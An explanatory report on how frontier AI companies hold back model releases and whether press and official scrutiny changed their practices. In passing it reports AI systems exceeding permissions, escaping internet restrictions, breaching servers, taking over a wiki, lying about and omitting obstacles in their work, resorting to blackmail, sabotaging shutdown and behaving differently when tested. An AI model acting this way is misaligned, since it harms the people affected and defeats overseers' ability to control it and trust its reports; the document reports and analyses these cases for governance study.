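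Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot impose such a framework, and nobody yet knows whether it would cover testing.

| Measure | Would it cover a model before launch? | Whom did it bind by early December 2026? |
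|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed if the company never launches the model | Companies that provide models in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Brennan Center's argument | Yes | Nobody |
| China's planned standards | Probably | Nobody yet |
| Paris Call | Possibly, through incident alerts | Nobody in law; the signatories made a public promise |
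| UN framework | Unknown | Nobody |

European politicians broadly support a wider agreement. In October's parliamentary debate, Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, pointed to existing forums such as the G7, the G20 and the network of national AI safety institutes. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said that Europe had to talk to people it disagrees with, including China. China and the United States, where most frontier models are built, did not sign the Paris Call, even though its promises are modest.

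## Ways of holding back a release

European officials can take a model off sale only after a company has launched it. Before that, the company usually decides, and a headline saying it has "held back" a model could mean several things. The public may get the model next month, only a few banks may get it, or nobody outside the company ever will. Five practices need separate names because they protect against different risks:

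| Practice | What the company does | Risk it mainly lowers | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Launches a model and widens access in steps | A fault or new form of misuse spreads everywhere at once | Criminals may get the model in the end |
| Restricted release | Launches only to vetted organisations or users | Misuse by strangers | The model may misbehave for honest users |
| Delay | Postpones a launch it still intends to make | Customers get a model with faults the company could have fixed | Staff may be using the model in the meantime |
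| Cancellation | Gives up the launch of a particular model | That model harms customers or others through them | The model still exists, and the next one may share its faults |
| Internal use only | Uses a model without launching it | Misuse by customers and copying by rivals | Loss of control, theft and little outside scrutiny |

Companies often combine these practices. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, then launched it to a limited set of organisations with a plan to widen access.

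### Staged and restricted release

Staged release became well known through GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls it arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

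That result doesn't show whether the caution was necessary, since GPT-2 may not have been much use to fraudsters. The plan also couldn't stop others from releasing a similar model, and in August 2019 two graduate students published their own replication of the full-sized version.

OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 to everyone at each step, and could not take a version back once people had downloaded it. With Astra, the company keeps the model on its own servers and gives more people access to the same model at each step. It can stop if something goes wrong, but a small group of approved early users will reveal little about what criminals would try.

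A restricted release differs from the first step of a staged release in that the company hasn't committed to a second step. Anthropic restricted its release of Claude Mythos Preview, which kept out many defenders as well as attackers.

### Delays and paused training

OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). A delay like this is useful if the company finds faults and can fix them, but it can also reduce the company's lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

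The United States as a whole may lose less from a delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to copy, so the gap in what the two countries can build might hardly change. The delay wouldn't slow the development of stronger models inside the companies.

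The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" rating calls for safeguards before launch, and a "Critical" rating, the highest, also calls for them during development. GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite a Critical rating for its hacking ability, so the rating does not prohibit release.

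After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI paused some training again in late September. It stopped training its top models on tasks involving external tools after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost".

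Postponing a launch would not have prevented that escape or the Hugging Face breach, because both could happen before customers had access to the models. Sam Altman similarly said that older safety frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable.

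### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. Gangwar (2026) put it much more bluntly than Jain in the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*.

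NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because an agent that keeps trying after an ordinary obstacle may also keep trying after being refused permission. Its developer has to teach it the difference. OpenAI has not shown such a connection, though Jain did speak of a trade-off in safety work.

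GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of the GPT-6.2 models for behaviours including bypassing restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle blocking their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

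The launched model had improved at staying within its permissions but had partly got worse at reporting its work, the two areas where GPT-6.1 fell short. OpenAI may have judged the omissions less serious than GPT-6.1's, or been satisfied with the extra instructions. It does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores, so outsiders can't tell, or check that it held both models to the same standard.

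The test results are also harder to interpret than they look because, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This awareness can make a model look better or worse in tests than it is in ordinary use. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

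Cancelling GPT-6.1's launch protected the people who would have used it, but the model still existed. Jain said OpenAI's bar was particularly high for models it releases to users, so the bar for internal use may be lower. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1.

### Models for internal use only

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Their main concerns, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat by rewarding them for passing tests, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some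 wanted to stop training altogether. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise that would give outsiders limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

On 4 December Anthropic published charts that include three stronger unreleased models, from August, September and November, so the evidence that such models exist does not depend on anonymous sources. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest launched model, on the company's measure of general capability.

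OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The Hugging Face breach showed that Anthropic is right about internal models. Keeping a model internal removes the risk that a customer misuses it, but not the risk that it escapes from a test.

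A company may also keep a model to itself for reasons unrelated to safety. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

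The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power, because a company cannot use the same chips for research while they are serving customers. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Only six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous abilities. Participants also gave reasons to doubt that companies would be secretive. Ten pointed to companies' need for revenue and investment, and seven thought governments would intervene.

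The 25 participants are a small, self-selected group. The researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the 2026 breaches, after which more participants might have mentioned safety. But a company's reasons for holding back a model matter, because a company acting out of caution can look the same as one that wants to get ahead, although a cautious company would also limit its own use of the model.

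### Changing the model

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot vet its users or withdraw it later, but it can try to make the model less dangerous. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026, with the weights following on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

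The removal doubled the share of the test the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor. One likely reason is that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general programming ability, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, and a developer can't remove that ability without spoiling the product. Anyone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material. The measure therefore makes hacking somewhat harder for everyone, including people no company would vet, but it can't replace control over access.

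### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. Pacing means slowing the rate at which companies make models more capable, though news reports sometimes treated the proposal as a call to release models more slowly. Elon Musk endorsed the essay and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would still use those capabilities internally, so withholding them from the public would not address Amodei's main worries.

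One of those worries is that AI now helps to build its successors, so it could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The other is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thought an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can use present models to study how such failures arise.

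His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
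3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps are harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Without a set threshold, the US could keep seeking a larger lead and never slow down.

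In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days.

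Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to judge because it exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Embedded evaluators could check both the delay and the 14-day rule, which is a good reason to start with them.

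### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safeguards and human abilities improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding, even if it was perfectly aligned. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than human control of the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

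The test for the first limit would be whether developers can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Pachocki had suggested common limits eight days earlier, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first one should be or when it should apply.

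He did propose a measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity. At each point in a text it was not trained on, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The average loss over the whole text is the pretraining loss, and perplexity is the exponential of that average.

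OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds on average to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 to choosing among 2.2. Pachocki associates this apparently small drop with the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He considers loss a more lasting measure than ordinary benchmarks, which become useless once models reach the top score.

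### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a poor basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an agent. The Chinese site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

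| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

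Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which flawed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. Anthropic's automated tests give this some support, since misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models became larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a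 limit could use the time to find better training methods.

Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he named, including that loss is hard to compare between companies and misses advances outside pretraining. He wanted to use loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's figures refute only a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI had not proposed. Larsen and colleagues sensibly conclude that even a simple limit on perplexity would do some good, but other proposals would do more.

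Kaplan proposes combining benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitors, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and embedded auditors. He also proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor, because delaying a launch does not address the risk from that internal use.

Limits on computing power also have problems. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and many with far fewer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting only the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, not what they use for safety research or serving customers. Companies would have a motive to relabel their work to avoid the limit,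 so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases towards it.

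## Whether scrutiny changed what companies do

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies restricted some launches, cancelled another, published accounts of their own incidents and let outside investigators read their agents' transcripts. Journalists and officials were watching them closely for most of that time. This attention may have caused the changes, but the companies also had to consider new laws, customers, their own test results and, in Anthropic's case, a share sale.

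### What the causal claim requires

If a newspaper criticises a company in March and the company changes its practice in April, the newspaper may deserve the credit, or April may be when the company had planned to change anyway. The claim that scrutiny caused the change is convincing to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The change followed the scrutiny, and the company had not already planned it.
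2. The company gives the scrutiny as a reason, or its documents do.
3. Rival causes, such as a law, customers' demands, a share sale or the company's own tests, explain the change less well.
4. Companies that escaped the scrutiny did not change in the same way.

A company's stated reason for changing its practices is weak evidence of whether scrutiny caused the change. Executives would usually rather credit their own principles than press coverage, though before legislators they may prefer to say they responded to criticism. Comparisons with other companies are better evidence but difficult to make, because there are only a few frontier developers and they all follow the same news. If criticism of one company scares the others into changing too, the comparison will suggest that the criticism had no effect, even though it influenced all of them.

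Scrutiny also ranges from a reporter's email to a Commerce Department order. When an official orders a change, scrutiny works through the law, so the law doesn't count as a rival cause of the change.

### The missing safety reports of 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, the safety report that Google calls a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out on 9 April that the company had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had told them a week earlier that the report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The publication Transformer objected that, without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done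 any safety evaluations.

Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. One AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its promises was "inaccurate". It also said it would publish a fuller report only "once per model family". A longer document followed in late June.

In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They also complained that Google still would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google then told Fortune that the institute and other outsiders had tested it. This small disclosure is probably the clearest effect of the episode, because reporters had been asking since April. It is harder to credit the reporters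 with the card, because Google had said it was coming before their story ran, although in reply to their questions.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and the company's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The 2023 White House pledge gives OpenAI some support, since its first version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But GPT-4.1 was almost certainly a frontier model under the definition Brundage and colleagues propose, which covers models within a year of the state of the art. A company determines which reports it owes when it decides which of its models are "frontier". OpenAI opened a public web page about its safety evaluations in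 May, but does not appear to have published a safety report for GPT-4.1.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) that Musk and the xAI team never mentioned in their hour-long presentation that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" the day before. xAI also published no system card. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company did not respond when asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Researchers at rival companies criticized the lack of a published card, which anyone could verify. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", and an OpenAI researcher quoted by Futurism pointed out that even China's DeepSeek published system cards.

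The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI published it with a new safety framework, a policy that describes how a developer will identify and limit severe risks. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that, for misalignment, xAI would accept any model that was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI broke the new policy almost immediately when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

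xAI has kept publishing cards, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. Criticism may explain the Grok 4 card better than the later ones. The European Union's duties for the most capable models began to apply that August, and California's governor signed SB 53, which requires a similar document, in September.

### The four tests in five cases

| Case | Did the change follow the scrutiny? | Did the company give it as a reason? | Are rival causes weaker? | Did companies under less scrutiny act differently? |
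|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reports, 2025: Google and xAI publish late, OpenAI does not | Yes, for Google and xAI | No | Unclear, given earlier promises and new EU duties | Unclear; Anthropic published a full card without such pressure |
| Mythos Preview: Anthropic restricts the release | No, unless private talks with officials count | No | No, its own tests explain the decision | No useful comparison |
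| Fable 5: Anthropic withdraws it and adds a filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, comparable models stayed on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI cancels the launch | Yes, after two months of scrutiny | No | No, its own tests explain the decision | Unclear |
| OpenAI publishes incidents after July 2026 | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the coverage began, and the restriction caused most of that coverage. The company had spoken to officials beforehand, but it gave the model's hacking ability as its reason for the restriction, and nothing public contradicts that.

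Fable 5 is the only case that passes all four tests, and the scrutiny in that case was an order from the Commerce Department. Outside experts mostly opposed the order and asked the government to allow the model back. Passing the tests shows only that officials changed what Anthropic did. If weaker models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic reported, the withdrawal may not have made anyone safer.

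GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in OpenAI's own safety evaluations, which is reason enough not to release it. OpenAI cancelled the model less than three weeks after Senator Hawley's letter about the Hugging Face breach, and scrutiny may have contributed indirectly by raising the score a model needed to pass. To check this, one would have to compare GPT-6.1's unpublished scores with those of models that OpenAI launched before July.

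The strongest evidence that reporting changed what companies do is OpenAI's publication of incidents. OpenAI promised regular disclosure only after Reuters and outside researchers exposed its agents' takeover of a German wiki, and it acknowledged then that it needed to be more open. European law is a weak alternative explanation, because it requires a report to officials and not to the public. Pressure from prosecutors is a stronger one, because Alabama had already announced a subpoena, and a company that expects to hand over its records loses less by publishing some of them first. Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google confirmed its own break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked, but Anthropic searched its records and published what it found soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, before reporters had exposed anything.

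### A model of the press as regulator

Five cases cannot show under what conditions press coverage works. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether the press alone, without government, could make safe products profitable. Their paper, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, uses evolutionary game theory, which studies populations in which people gradually copy the most successful strategy. One of its real examples is a 2024 investigation by the news site Vox, which found that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses.

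Their model has two populations, creators of AI products and users. A creator makes either a safe product or an unsafe one. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the advice of a news outlet. The good outlet investigates and is right about a creator with probability *q*, but following it costs the user *n*. The bad outlet is free and amounts to tossing a coin. A user gains *b* from a safe product and loses a larger amount, *l*, from an unsafe one. A creator earns *r* whenever somebody adopts its product and pays *s* to make it safe. These are the average payoffs when one user meets one creator:

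| User's strategy | User's payoff: safe product | User's payoff: unsafe product | Creator's payoff: safe product | Creator's payoff: unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt none | 0 | 0 | −*s* | 0 |
| Adopt all | *b* | −*l* | *r* − *s* | *r* |
| Follow the bad outlet | 0.5*b* | −0.5*l* | 0.5*r* − *s* | 0.5*r* |
| Follow the good outlet | *qb* − *n* | −(1 − *q*)*l* − *n* | *qr* − *s* | (1 − *q*)*r* |

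Only followers of the good outlet treat safe and unsafe creators differently, so only they can make safety worth its cost, *s*. If they are a share *g* of all users, a safe product earns *g*(2*q* − 1)*r* more than an unsafe one, and safety is worthwhile when that exceeds *s*. In one of the paper's settings, where *q* is 0.9, *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1, this happens once about 31% of users follow the good outlet. If safety costs twice as much, the share has to be about 63%, and if *s* is above 0.32, safety is not worthwhile even if everyone follows the outlet. In the simulations, safe development broke down at a somewhat lower safety cost, about 0.25. It also broke down when following the good outlet cost more than about 0.35.

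Users also have a threshold. With *b* at 0.4, *l* at 0.8 and *n* at 0.05, users do better by paying for good information than by adopting everything only while fewer than about 88% of creators are safe. When good reporting pushes the share above that, users stop paying and trust everyone, unsafe creators exploit them, and good reporting becomes worth paying for again. The simulated populations went through this cycle repeatedly.

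The outcome also depends on the initial mixture of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million mixtures, and 38.6% of them ended with every creator making unsafe products and no user adopting any. When they simulated small populations in which individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the populations moved out of that state.

The model shows that press coverage could be enough, but it doesn't test whether it has been. It also leaves out much of what happened in 2026. In the model, an unsafe product harms only the person who adopted it, but Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into its servers. The model also assumes that each user follows at most one outlet and that no outlet is biased. Finally, it assumes that the good outlet is equally accurate whatever creators disclose, so a creator cannot protect itself by saying nothing. In practice,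 reporters learned about the blackmail tests from Anthropic's system card and would have known much less if the company had kept it short.

### Grades for promises

The White House pledges of 2023 give a longer record of how companies act under public scrutiny when nobody can punish them. Wang and colleagues graded the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of that year. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

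Every company got credit for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway, but even OpenAI, the top scorer, got none for reporting its models' limitations. A company that scored zero on a promise may have kept it without saying so, particularly in security, where there are good reasons for silence. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. Companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those in the second, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' normal practice was already closer to the pledge. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each promise, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done without the pledge.

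Later gradings of the companies' safety frameworks were harsher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because AI is a young industry, while the others have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so many companies could do better with methods their competitors already use.

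Criticism can lead a company to publish a missing document without committing to much in it, as a comparison of successive versions of company frameworks suggests. The framework that xAI published after the criticism of Grok 4 was weaker in places than its February draft. The draft had promised outside testing of safeguards, but the new version said only that xAI "may" give outsiders certain information. Such a change from "would" to "may" is much harder to notice than Grok 4's missing card, which critics spotted at once. Google DeepMind's revised framework replaced the names of three oversight bodies with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified these changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it explained why at length.

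Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluations but requires none, and lets the chief executive reject the safety advisers' recommendations. The finding that it requires none is partly a result of their method, since hardly any voluntary policy could pass that test. The chief executive's power is a more substantial complaint. The framework also describes what OpenAI might do if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that this passage drew criticism. Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such clauses let companies lower their standards in response to competitors' behaviour, even as journalists press them to keep those standards.

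SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This makes the company's commitments enforceable, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to weaken the wording, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

### Whether scrutiny punishes openness

Some people worry that scrutiny makes companies more secretive. Goldman (2025) raised this concern in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, five days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had published a 120-page system card that led to headlines about blackmail, and people on social media said the results made them distrust the company. Other developers might well decide to publish less, which would be sensible if the companies that publish most get the worst headlines and those headlines harm them.

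The first premise is plainly at least partly right. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently published their model cards late or not at all, and Google's six-page card contained no material for a story about blackmail. The public learned from Anthropic's later study, not from Google, that Gemini 2.5 Pro resorted to blackmail about as often as Claude Opus 4.

But companies that stayed silent still got bad headlines. Google and xAI were criticized because they had published nothing. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale. Within days of OpenAI opening its web page on safety evaluations, the research group Palisade announced that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Openness therefore hurts a company less than it seems to, though a story about a missing document is less interesting than one about blackmail and probably does less harm.

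The late and missing cards from Google and OpenAI, which Goldman cites as signs of the problem, came before the Opus 4 headlines and so cannot have been a reaction to them. Anthropic published more after those headlines. Within a month it released the larger study of 16 models, with its methods, so that others could repeat the tests. In May 2026 it explained how it had trained the behaviour out of its models and said that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again included unflattering results. OpenAI also disclosed more after the bad coverage of July 2026, although reporters and prosecutors had to press it.

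xAI is a better example of retreat. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is organised around safety, beginning with malicious use and loss of control. In July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described its "primary purpose" as detailing what the model can do and where it is most useful, and it has no section on loss of control. The card is dated six days after the launch reported in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the statement of purpose and gives about 20 pages to capabilities and 11 to safety. Those 11 pages do contain real results, and a revision five days later listed corrections to several of them. xAI has not blamed the press for the change of emphasis, and its worst coverage over safety reports came when it had published none. A company may fill a card with benchmark scores simply because they help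 to sell the model.

Anthropic seems to have made its most important known redactions for a different reason. It gave the evaluator METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

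The reason Anthropic gave for the redactions concerns competitors rather than bad publicity. The redactions also did not spare it embarrassment, because METR still published its main conclusion and separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and readers who cannot see the missing passages have to take the company's reason on trust. METR's staff read the evidence before Anthropic removed it, but reporters and investors could not.

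The argument about openness is therefore more useful as a warning than as a description of what companies did. It is strongest where publication is voluntary, because a candid company can then look worse than a rival that discloses nothing. A law requiring every developer to publish reduces that disadvantage. It has less effect on how much each developer discloses, and a company can still comply by publishing a document written mainly for its customers.
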